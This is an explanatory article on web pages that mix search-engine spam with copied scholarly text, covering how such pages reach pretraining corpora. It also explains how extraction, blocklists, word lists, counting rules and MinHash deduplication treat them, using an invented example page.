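# Web pages that mix spam with scholarly text: how training-data filters handle them and what models learn from them

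## What mixed spam and scholarly pages are and how they reach training data

A mixed page is a web page that contains both spam and legitimate text. The legitimate text here is usually scholarly. For example, a page might contain several paragraphs of a medical paper surrounded by lines of pornographic search phrases. A program that gathers text for a language model may well keep such a page, and the model then learns from both the paper and the spam.

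Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, a program that predicts text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text, called the corpus. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) explains that a pretraining corpus is too big for people to write, label or review by hand, so developers select its contents automatically. Mixed pages are awkward for automatic selection because keeping the whole page lets in spam, while dropping it loses sound science.

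Search engine optimisation (SEO) spam consists of pages or passages written to rank in search engines rather than to be read. SEO also has honest practitioners. The crudest form of SEO spam is keyword stuffing, which Google's current spam policies define as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. The keywords often appear in lists or out of context, and on mixed pages they tend to be adult or gambling terms. A doorway page is built to rank for a particular search and send visitors to another page, where the spammer makes money. A mirror is a copy of a document at a different address from the original. Many mirrors are legitimate, such as those kept by archives and libraries, but a spam page that contains a copied paper is also a partial mirror of that paper.

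### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find new ones. Most open training corpora start from pages collected by the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit. Common Crawl says its archive goes back to 2008, exceeds ten petabytes and grows about once a month. It reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

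Two billion pages are a small sample of the web, so Common Crawl has to choose which sites to crawl. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. For a site x, the score is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, and a site two links away adds 1/2. The crawler includes high-scoring sites and takes more pages from them.

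Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the organisation prefers this measure because it avoids spam better than other measures of centrality. That may be true, but the measure does little to pick out good text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026, Common Crawl Foundation) compared how thoroughly the crawler had covered each of 5.65 million hosts (individual named sites, such as a university department's) with the share of the host's pages that a strict quality filter kept. The rank correlation was −0.08, which means the two were almost unrelated.

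The next step is text extraction. The crawler downloads HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, and an extractor removes the code and keeps the words. Common Crawl offers both the raw HTML and a ready-made plain-text version. Baack reports that it saves mostly HTML and leaves out the separate style files that control colour and layout. If a spammer uses a style file to print keywords in white on a white background, human readers can't see them. An extractor working from the HTML alone cannot detect that the keywords were invisible, so it keeps them along with the prose.

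Then the developers filter. Baack describes four usual approaches:

- Language filters keep pages in the wanted language, most often English.
- Heuristic filters are fixed rules that drop pages or lines by surface features. One such rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark; another drops any page that contains a word from a blocklist.
- Quality classifiers are small trained models that score how good a page is as training text, usually by its likeness to a reference collection such as Wikipedia.
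- Deduplication removes exact or near copies, of whole documents or of parts.

The order varies by corpus. Developers split the remaining text into tokens and train the model on it. Ostendorff notes that pretraining pipelines discard most crawled pages as low quality, so finding a mixed page in Common Crawl is weak evidence that any model was trained on it.

### Common Crawl's policy of not curating

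Common Crawl mostly chooses not to remove bad pages before people download its data. Its director told Baack that a removed page might be valuable to somebody. For example, a researcher measuring hate speech in a country needs data that includes it. The director therefore considers classifying content "sort of up to the downstream user". Common Crawl made the same argument about spam in a 2011 blog post, saying that people who want to build a spam filter need a crawl that contains spam.

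The organisation has since changed its mind about spam, at least in part. Staff now try to avoid it, and the engineer described it as the one case in which they monitor the collection and intervene by hand. They do this partly for quality and partly because some spam sites trap crawlers. The junk pages on these sites link to one another, and a crawler can spend most of its effort following the links. The director gave the example of a parked domain full of pages selling blenders. A single page containing half a medical paper doesn't trap crawlers, so this monitoring is unlikely to catch it.

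More recently, Common Crawl has added quality and topic labels from GneissWeb, an IBM project, so that users can filter the archive. The labels fit the old policy because the pages stay in the archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that model builders work from filtered derivatives such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. Any judgement about a mixed page is therefore left to whoever made the derivative.

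According to an undated text on Common Crawl's site, spam should not affect language work as long as it makes up a very low percentage of documents. On the early web, the percentage was not very low. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, gathered three hand counts from crawls of 2002 and 2003, which found spam in 6.9% of 535 pages, 8.1% of 751 pages and 18% of 748 sites. From these they estimated that 10 to 15% of web content was spam. The counts are more than twenty years old and come from other crawlers, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate in today's Common Crawl. Each page or site was also counted as either spam or not spam, so the number of mixed pages is unknown.

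### Why a spammer wants real prose

It is not obvious why anyone selling pornography would bother with a medical paper. The answer lies in how search engines match pages to queries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, two Stanford computer scientists, explain it with TF-IDF, the basic formula behind the text matching of the time. The score of a page p for a query q is

TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) · IDF(t),

where the sum runs over every term t that occurs in both. TF(t), the term frequency, is the term's share of the words on the page. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is in their simple version the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain the term. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its TF is 0.2; if 4 of 40 documents contain it, its IDF is 10; and the word adds 2 to the page's score. The IDF depends mostly on other people's pages, so a spammer can do little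 about it. The words on the spammer's own page are another matter.

The taxonomy lists four ways to exploit this, including repetition and dumping. Repetition means using a few target terms many times, which raises their TF and makes the page look very relevant to a few searches. Dumping means adding a large number of unrelated terms, sometimes entire dictionaries, so that the page scores above zero for many searches. It works well for rare queries because few pages match them, so even a poor page can rank near the top.

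Both methods produce text unlike anything a person would write, and search engines learned to filter out plain repetition. Spammers get around this filtering by weaving, which means copying an existing text and inserting spam terms at random positions. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, phrases about air tickets and hotel rooms interrupt a sentence about tactful speech. The copied words dilute the repeated spam terms, and the page also takes on the topic of the copied text. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, this works when the topic is so rare that only a small number of relevant pages exist. They give news articles as an example of text to copy, but by their reasoning a scholarly paper should work better, because a paper on an uncommon disease is full of terms that hardly any other page contains and that therefore have a high IDF.

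Phrase stitching, the last of the four, joins sentences or phrases from different sources. It produces content quickly, and the page may turn up in searches on any of the original topics. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes an example. While studying how web pages change over time, the three Microsoft researchers came across many machine-generated spam pages from a handful of servers in Germany, all assembled from a large stock of grammatical German sentences.

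For corpus cleaning, the important difference between these methods is where the spam meets the scholarly text. Woven spam sits inside sentences, so deleting whole lines can't separate it from the prose. Stitched text may be nonsense as a paragraph even when every sentence is fine on its own. Spam on separate lines above or below an intact paragraph is much easier to remove, at least in principle.

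Search engines also rank pages by the links that point to them, so spammers have a second use for good text. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use the term "honey pot" for a set of pages that offers something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, and also carries links, often hidden, to the page the spammer wants to promote. People link to the useful material and unwittingly raise the target page's rank. Copied papers would serve the same purpose. The text has to be good enough for people to recommend, so it could be almost clean once an extractor has dropped the links.

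Sites that copy papers to draw traffic are a related source. Some document-sharing sites host papers because their users want to read them, while others collect whatever will attract searches. Google's policies treat the second kind as scraping, which includes republishing other sites' content without adding anything of value or even citing the source. The distinction depends on the purpose of the copying, which a filter that uses only the text cannot determine, because a paper's text is the same on an honest archive and on a scraper's site.

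Google's current rules still explicitly forbid much of what the 2005 catalogue listed, including stitched content, hidden text, keyword stuffing and doorway abuse. They also forbid using generative AI tools to produce many pages without adding value. Spammers can now generate text instead of stealing it, though text copied from a real paper still has the advantage of real terminology.

### Spam on other people's sites

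Spammers can also add spam to a site that already has prose, rather than copying prose onto a spam site. The mildest version is a blog comment with a casino link, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina already described as a growing nuisance. Break-ins are more serious, and Google distinguishes two kinds. In page injection, an intruder adds new spam pages and may leave the existing ones untouched. In content injection, the intruder alters existing pages, for instance by adding hidden links or text. Only content injection produces a mixed page in the strict sense, but page injection produces a mixed site, which affects any filter that judges pages by their address. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) reports that such break-ins promote online gambling and unlicensed pharmacies, among other things, and cites earlier work that put the median time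 to recovery at around 15 days.

Spammers are drawn to university sites because search engines trust them. In April 2026 Alex Shakhov, the founder of a cybersecurity consulting firm, found that someone had taken over 34 subdomains of universities' .edu addresses. (A subdomain is a named part of a larger address, such as a laboratory's site under its university's name.) According to EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found*, the sites served pornographic spam, which Google had indexed. The victims included MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Columbia. EdScoop lists 34 institutions, but it counts the San Diego Supercomputer Center separately from UC San Diego, which the center is part of. The universities had left address records in place for projects that had ended, and nobody was keeping track of them. Rudgers (2026) describes the same campaign in *Dangling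 CNAMEs*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance.

EdScoop reports pornographic spam on hijacked pages at scholarly addresses but mentions no scholarly text on those pages, so the case provides no evidence either way about spam mixed into scholarly prose. It does show that an address ending in .edu is not enough reason to include a page in a corpus.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) spent three years monitoring company, government and university web addresses that pointed to rented cloud services. The number of addresses they monitored grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million. They identified 20,904 hijacks, and between May 2020 and 2023 they counted 264 abused university subdomains. Three quarters of the pages they collected contained search spam. Gambling was the most common topic, at 67%, while adult content made up 7%.

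The researchers found that about 62% of the search spam used doorway pages. Most of the doorways they observed were about gambling and carried Wikipedia text on the subject, so they combined spam with sound reference prose in bulk. The percentages are estimates, because the researchers inspected 100 pages by hand and found the rest by matching keywords. The copied text was encyclopaedic rather than scholarly, but a spammer could copy an open-access paper just as easily.

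How much of this ends up in Common Crawl depends on timing and the crawler's limits. The hijackers uploaded nearly 500 million files, an average of 31,810 per site, but Common Crawl takes only a sample from any site, so it would have picked up a small part of them at most. Many hijacks ended within 15 days and could have fallen between two monthly crawls, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, long enough to span at least one complete crawl. Common Crawl's ranking of sites may also help the spam. According to Baack, Common Crawl passes a domain's centrality score down to its pages. If that extends to subdomains, spam on a hijacked subdomain of a famous university starts with a high score.

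A new corpus can include an old copy of a spam page that a university removed from its site long ago. Common Crawl describes its raw files as append-only and immutable once written, and developers commonly combine crawls from several years. Filters catch some of these pages but miss others. The multilingual corpus mC4 contains a news page wrapped in spam, and networks of Slovak spam sites have turned up in a corpus after filtering.

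### The example page

Real mixed pages differ so much that it helps to follow one example through the filtering steps. The example page is invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

The page has 40 lines. Ten are paragraphs copied from a 6,000-word open-access medical paper. The other thirty are ten-word adult search phrases without final punctuation.

| Part of the page | Lines | Words |
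|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs from the medical paper | 10 | 700 |
| Adult search phrases | 30 | 300 |
| Whole page | 40 | 1,000 |

Spam makes up three quarters of the page's lines, but 70% of its words are medical text. A rule that counts lines can therefore classify the page differently from one that counts words. The 700 copied words are just under 12% of the paper, and the remaining 5,300 are elsewhere on the web.

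The page comes in two versions, which differ only in the phrases. Version A has 15 different phrases that each appear twice, while version B has 30 different phrases. In the taxonomy's terms, A is closer to repetition and B to dumping. A word that occurs in one phrase and nowhere else on the page has a TF of 0.002 in version A, where it appears twice among 1,000 words, and 0.001 in version B, where it appears once. Each phrase in version B therefore has half the weight, but the page can match twice as many searches. For a filter, the more basic difference is that version A contains repeated lines and version B contains none.

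The example page is easier to clean than many real ones because its spam and its medical text never share a line. A perfect line-by-line cleaner could therefore recover all 700 words, which would be impossible if the spammer had inserted the phrases into the paragraphs.

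## The first filters: text extraction, address lists, word lists and counting rules

A crawl holds billions of pages, so developers start with the filters that need the least computation. These filters use a page's HTML tags, its address, the presence of particular words, or simple counts of words and lines, and they don't analyze what the text means.

### Turning HTML into text

Besides stripping out the code, a good extractor removes boilerplate such as menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which it distributes in WET files, still contains a lot of boilerplate. Developers who want cleaner text go back to the raw HTML and run an extractor of their own. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three open-source tools that large open corpora rely on:

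- jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as main text or boilerplate by its length, its share of link text and its frequency of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). It favours full sentences.
- trafilatura applies hand-written rules and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. Its designers wanted it to keep lists, tables and comments as well as prose.
- resiliparse uses simple rules about tags and text patterns, and its main advantage is speed.

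Trafilatura, resiliparse and jusText all give better training text than the WET files. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the making of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the company Hugging Face. It reports an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one change, in which models trained on trafilatura's output clearly outscored those trained on WET text. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) reports average benchmark scores of 40.57% for WET text, 44.02% for resiliparse, 44.29% for trafilatura and 44.74% for jusText.

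The choice of extractor affects which pages survive filtering, even though the last three scores are very close. When Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the same filters on each extractor's output, only 39% of the pages that survived did so under more than one extractor. A mixed page can therefore end up in one corpus but not another, even if both developers apply the same filters to the same crawl.

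Judging by the tools' designs rather than by measurements, jusText is the most likely to discard the example page's search phrases as boilerplate, because they contain few stop words and are often links. trafilatura is more likely to keep them, because it is designed to preserve lists. jusText also generally removes whole tables, including scholarly ones, while resiliparse sometimes merges columns and trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which a fifth of the data came from pages with tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The models scored 11.9% with resiliparse's text, 3.7% with trafilatura's and 1.6% with jusText's.

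An extractor can't detect keywords hidden from human readers through a separate style file. Other hidden text is easier to find, because the HTML itself may mark a block as hidden, and an extractor can include a rule for that. Li, Gardner and colleagues class hidden elements as boilerplate, but their experiments cover page survival, benchmark scores, tables and code, not how much hidden text survives. A corpus builder should probably assume that some of it does.

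Extraction also determines where lines begin and end, which affects every rule that counts lines. If the spammer had put the example page's search phrases in one comma-separated block, an extractor would probably return a single 300-word line, and a rule against repeated lines would not flag it.

### Address lists

The test that takes the least computation uses only the page's address. Most open corpora that filter by address start from the UT1 blocklist, a collection of lists sorted by theme (adult, gambling, blogs and so on) that schools normally use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022), both people and automated programs add entries, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the blocklist two or three times a week.

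*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the most detailed account of using the list. RefinedWeb is a web corpus built to train the Falcon models. Its developers selected 4.6 million domains from the list and tested them on 832 million pages, of which 0.73% matched. They then inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and found that some were harmless, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed.

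A blocklist can't keep up with new sites, so the RefinedWeb developers also scored the words in each address. They used three word lists:

- For the strictest list, a match anywhere in the address is enough, even inside a longer string, because some sites break up adult words to avoid detection. The developers left out short strings that occur in innocent words such as "massachusetts".
- For the second list, which includes "porn", the match must be a whole word.
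- For the third list, which includes "webcam" and "escort", the address must contain at least two matches. This protects medical and legal pages whose addresses contain a single suspicious word.

Address filtering works well for sites devoted to pornography but much less well for the hijacked university subdomains described earlier. A university's domain isn't on the blocklist, and adding it would remove the whole university from the corpus. The word score helps only if the spammer put a listed word in the address, so a page of adult phrases passes both tests if its address contains only a laboratory's name and a number.

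Gambling spam is even more likely to pass the address filters. Frieß and colleagues found that gambling was the most common topic on hijacked sites, but about 99% of the entries that RefinedWeb took from UT1 are adult sites, and only 1,365 (0.03%) are in the gambling category. The example words that the RefinedWeb paper gives for its address score are also all sexual.

RefinedWeb's address filter also blocks well-known sources of good text, because the developers expected people to combine the corpus with curated collections. The blocked sources include arXiv and the main address of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which hosts the PubMed Central archive of medical papers. If the paper on the example page came from PubMed Central, the filter would remove the clean original and might keep the spam copy. This does no harm if the developer adds the archive back from another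 source, but anyone who trains on RefinedWeb alone gets only the copy.

### Word lists

A word list is the obvious way to catch a spam page at a respectable address, because it applies to the page's text. The best-known example was used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) report removing every page, however long, that contained even one word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

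*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, not to filter training data. Wrongly blocking "sex" does almost no harm in search suggestions, but it is a problem in a corpus because a medical paper that reports the sex of its participants contains a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had excluded and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. This doesn't show that the other 69% of removals were mistakes, though people often cite it that way. A page with 700 words of medicine and 300 words of pornographic phrases could easily have been placed in a medical cluster. Some of the apparently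 innocent pages may therefore have been mixed pages, and the study doesn't show how many.

The list also removed some people's writing more than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The researchers also read 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

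In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found a similar bias in newer data. They applied the list to samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people it removed. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people of post-colonial origin, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. These percentages are much lower than those for dialects, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier dropped only the sentence with the listed word, whereas C4 dropped the entire page.

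Many developers have since abandoned the word list. DeepMind's researchers used Google's SafeSearch filter for their Gopher model, and the RefinedWeb developers relied on web addresses alone. Penedo and colleagues tested most of C4's rules for FineWeb, but the word list isn't among the ones they describe. Less is known about what companies with closed models do. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and Claude.

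With its adult search phrases intact, the example page would almost certainly fail the word list in either version. C4 also deleted every line without final punctuation, which would remove all of those phrases. Raffel and colleagues list the two rules without stating which ran first. If the word list ran first, C4 would lose the page's 700 words of medicine along with its 300 words of spam. If the punctuation rule ran first, the word list would apply only to the medical paragraphs, which would survive unless they contained a listed word.

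### Counting rules

The remaining low-compute filters count surface features. The most widely copied set comes from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. The rules were written for MassiveWeb, the web portion of Gopher's corpus, so people call them the Gopher rules or the MassiveWeb rules. Rae and colleagues wanted to remove search-engine keywords, among other things, and they chose rules over a trained classifier because they worried that a classifier would discard certain dialects.

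The first group of rules tests whether a page resembles ordinary English. A page stays if it meets all these conditions:

- It has between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean length of 3 to 10 characters.
- It has at most 0.1 hash signs per word and at most 0.1 ellipses per word.
- At most 90% of its lines start with a bullet point and at most 30% end with an ellipsis.
- At least 80% of its words contain a letter.
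- It contains at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

The second group of rules measures repetition. These rules remove a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if duplicate lines contain more than 20% of its characters. The same two limits apply to paragraphs. Other limits apply to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The most frequent 2-gram may cover at most 20% of the characters, the most frequent 3-gram 18% and the most frequent 4-gram 16%. For longer n-grams, the limit applies to all duplicated n-grams of the same length combined, and it falls by one percentage point per added word, from 15% for 5-grams to 10% for 10-grams.

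C4's rules are simpler, and several delete single lines rather than whole pages. C4 kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It also deleted any line that mentioned JavaScript. It dropped whole pages if they had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

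FineWeb combines the two sets and adds three rules of its own. Earlier developers had mostly found their rules by reading bad pages. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics and looked for values that were common only in the worse one. That gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained models to test each, and kept the three that helped most:

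| A page goes if | Limit | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| few of its lines end in punctuation | 0.12 or less | 10.14% |
| duplicate lines hold many of its characters | 0.10 or more | 12.47% |
| many of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 0.67 or more | 3.73% |

The second filter is the Gopher rule with its limit halved. Together, the three filters removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

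The case for counting rules is fairly strong. Rae and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on successive versions of their corpus, and the quality rules brought a large improvement. *RedPajama* (2024) also found that the Gopher rules generally helped. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) got its best results by combining all the Gopher rules with C4's punctuation rule. These experiments used small models and mostly tested general language ability, so they provide little evidence about how the rules affect a model's knowledge of science.

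Results for the punctuation rule by itself are mixed. Penedo and colleagues found that it raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, more than any other single C4 rule. In *RedPajama*, C4's line rules alone had a negligible effect on the combined benchmark score. Despite the HellaSwag gain, Penedo and colleagues left the punctuation rule out of FineWeb because it removed around 30% of all tokens.

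### The example page under the counting rules

In version A of the example page, each of the 15 search phrases appears twice. If only the second copy counts as a duplicate, 15 of the page's 40 lines are duplicates, a share of 0.375. This is above Gopher's limit of 0.30, so the filter removes the page. Version B has no duplicate lines, so its share is 0.

The character rules depend on word length. If all words on the page are equally long on average, the 15 duplicate lines in version A, which hold 150 of the 1,000 words, contain 0.15 of the characters. That is under Gopher's limit of 0.20 but over FineWeb's limit of 0.10. Medical words tend to be longer than search terms, which would lower the share, but they would have to be about 1.7 times as long to bring it below 0.10.

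| Rule | Limit | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: duplicate lines | over 0.30 | 0.375, out | 0, stays |
| Gopher: characters in duplicate lines | over 0.20 | 0.15, stays | 0, stays |
| Gopher: characters in duplicate 10-grams | over 0.10 | 0.15, out | 0, stays |
| FineWeb: characters in duplicate lines | 0.10 or more | 0.15, out | 0, stays |
| FineWeb: lines ending in punctuation | 0.12 or less | 0.25, stays | 0.25, stays |
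| FineWeb: lines under 30 characters | 0.67 or more | 0, stays | 0, stays |

The 10-gram rule is a useful backup for version A. If an extractor joined all the phrases into one line, the duplicate-line rules would miss the repetition, but each repeated phrase would still be a repeated 10-gram.

Version B passes everything in the table, even if its phrases have a lot in common. If all 30 phrases contained the same four-word string, that string would cover 120 of the 1,000 words, or 0.12, which is below Gopher's limit of 0.16 for the most frequent 4-gram. A spammer could therefore build every phrase around one search term and change only the other words.

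Both versions also pass Gopher's tests for ordinary English because of the medical text. The 30 phrases alone might well fail, since a list of search terms may not contain even two of the eight common words, but the copied paragraphs contain plenty of them. The paragraphs also get the page past FineWeb's punctuation rule, because any rule that averages over a page lets good text make up for bad. The ten paragraphs raise the share of punctuated lines to 10/40 = 0.25, and the spammer would need at least 74 phrases, rather than 30, to bring it down to the limit.

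The rule about short lines could catch similar pages with shorter phrases. A ten-word phrase with five-letter words has 59 characters including spaces, well above the 30-character cutoff, but a four-word phrase has only 23. If all the phrases were that short, 30 of the 40 lines would count as short, a share of 0.75, and FineWeb would drop both versions.

C4's punctuation rule does best on this page. It deletes the 30 phrases, which have no final punctuation, and keeps the ten paragraphs, leaving all 700 words of medicine and no spam. This works because the rule is applied to each line separately, as are the trained models that some developers now use to clean pages. A spammer can easily defeat it by adding a full stop to each phrase or putting the search terms inside the paragraphs. The rule also deletes good material, because a paper's headings and most rows of its tables have no final punctuation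 either.

RefinedWeb also has line rules, but they target website clutter, such as lines in capitals, lines with only numbers, and short lines that contain phrases like "sign-in". None of these rules matches an ordinary search phrase. If they did match the spam on the example page, RefinedWeb would discard the whole page, because the spam makes up 30% of the words and the limit for flagged lines is 5%.

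So a version B page at a clean address passes the Gopher and FineWeb rules with all its spam. The page is invented, but there is evidence that real search spam passes such filters. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Fanar*, describe a corpus for an Arabic model. They applied 20 common counting rules, with limits they set by reading samples, and then a filter for offensive and adult language. Adverts and SEO content still got through, so they had to add trained filters. They discuss spam in general and don't report how much of it shared a page with good text.

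A C4 rule requiring three paragraphs of at least 200 characters can also reject good Arabic text. Abbas and colleagues give an example of a good article that fails because only one of its paragraphs is that long. For the multilingual corpus FineWeb2, the developers retuned most limits for each language, including Gopher's limit on duplicate lines, but they kept FineWeb's limit of 0.10 on the share of characters in duplicate lines for every language (*FineWeb2*, 2025). Version A would therefore fail that rule in any language, under the same assumption about word length.

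### What the rules cost technical text

The counting rules favor pages that resemble ordinary prose, which much technical writing does not. Equations contain many "words" without a letter. Mathematics written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for equations, is full of curly brackets, and C4's filters removed any page that contained even one.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much useful text the MassiveWeb rules can discard. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its first open-weight model, which anyone can download. Reflection's team applied the rules, with their standard limits, to the web pages on mathematics, code and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) that it had selected for Beam's training. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each of the three subjects, a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13%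 of all the distinct tokens in Beam's training data.

The 80% figure measures how much text the rules would remove. Reflection didn't report training a second model on the remaining text, so the figure doesn't show how much ability a model would lose. The team had also already chosen these pages as good, so the figure doesn't mean that the rules wrongly reject 80% of all technical pages on the web. But a developer who wants this kind of text can't run the standard rules first, because they would remove most of it.

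Reflection instead sorted pages by subject before filtering them. After removing exact copies, it had 97 billion documents. Three small classifiers scored each document for mathematics, code and STEM, in that order, and the first score above its threshold determined the document's group. Documents that passed no threshold went into an English or a non-English group. Each group then got its own rules.

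To find the rules, the team had a language model score a sample of several thousand documents per subject from 0 to 4. They then measured the efficiency of each possible rule F as

e(F) = (q_keep − q_all) / r,

where q_all is the average score before filtering, q_keep is the average score of what remains, and r is the share of tokens removed. For example, a rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1. Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The team searched for the most efficient rules, read some of the documents that each would remove, applied one, and repeated the search until the gains no longer justified the losses.

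The new rules removed 68.3% of tokens from general English pages, but 15.4% from STEM, 17.9% from code and 45.1% from mathematics. After finding that two popular open quality classifiers agreed poorly with human judgement, Reflection used its own to filter every group except mathematics a second time.

The delivery company Meituan reached a similar conclusion about the rules. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, checked each traditional rule on sampled pages and removed five, including the limits on bullet points and ellipses. They relaxed three others:

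| Rule | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of words | 50 | 25 |
| Maximum symbols per word | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Minimum share of alphabetic text | 0.8 | 0.26 |

They went further for technical text, letting pages that their model labels as mathematics, STEM or code skip the rules and go straight to a filter based on a trained model. With these changes, 87.3% of documents got past the rule stage, compared with 32.6% under the old limits.

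This gap alone can't prove that the old rules discard too much useful text, because a filter that removed nothing would keep 100%. Li, Zhou and colleagues treat it as proof, but their next filter, which uses a trained model, cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, so many of the pages that the new rules let through fell short of the team's own standard. Their better argument is that, in a sample, the new rules kept 90 to 95% of high-quality documents.

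Both companies assign a single subject to each page, and 70% of the words on the example page come from a medical paper. If the classifier counts medicine as STEM, the whole page gets the more lenient filtering meant for science. Version A fails the standard Gopher rules because of its repeated lines. CuraWeb would not apply those rules to it, so unless deduplication removed the page, whether it was kept would depend on the trained model's scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety.

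## Duplicate removal and mirrored academic papers

The usual deduplication methods are poorly suited to catching the example page, even though 70% of its words come from a published paper. These methods compare whole documents, and the text shared by a 1,000-word page and a 6,000-word paper is a small part of the two combined.

### Exact hashing

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts give the same number, so a developer can hash every document and keep one from each group that shares a hash. Reflection used this method to reduce 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents, which it then sorted by subject. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar step that cut a web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

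Exact hashing works well when a crawler fetches an unchanged page many times. It fails on most mirrors, because a mirror usually has its own menu or footer, and even one different comma changes the hash. Two extractors can also produce different text from the same page.

### MinHash

MinHash finds documents that are similar without being identical. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used it in five steps:

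1. Split each document into overlapping five-word sequences. A 1,000-word page has 996 of them.
2. Hash every sequence with one hash function and keep only the smallest value.
3. Repeat this with other hash functions, 112 in all, so that 112 numbers represent the document.
4. Divide the numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.
5. Join matching documents into clusters and keep one document from each. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other.

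The method works because of a link between the smallest values and the Jaccard similarity of the two documents. If A and B are the sets of sequences in each, the Jaccard similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of different sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function in effect shuffles the sequences, so the smallest value in the combined set is equally likely to come from any of them. The two documents have the same smallest value only if it comes from a sequence they share, and the probability of that is s.

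The rest follows from the bands. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so the probability that none of the b bands agrees is (1 − s^r)^b. The documents therefore match with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Bands also make the search practical. The 12.8 billion documents in *Olmo 3* form about 8 × 10^19 pairs, far too many to compare, but a computer can quickly group documents with identical bands.

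P rises steeply around s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 for FineWeb. More hashes make the cut-off sharper. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hashes, in 450 bands of 20, which took much more computation. The table applies the formula to four pairs of documents.

| Pair of documents | s | FineWeb | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 6,000-word paper on two sites that each add 330 words of their own | 0.90 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
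| A 700-word abstract inside two different 150-word site templates | 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| Two spam pages with the same 700 medical words and different 300-word phrase lists | 0.54 | 9% | 0.2% |
| The example page and its source paper | 0.11 | 0.00003% | practically 0 |

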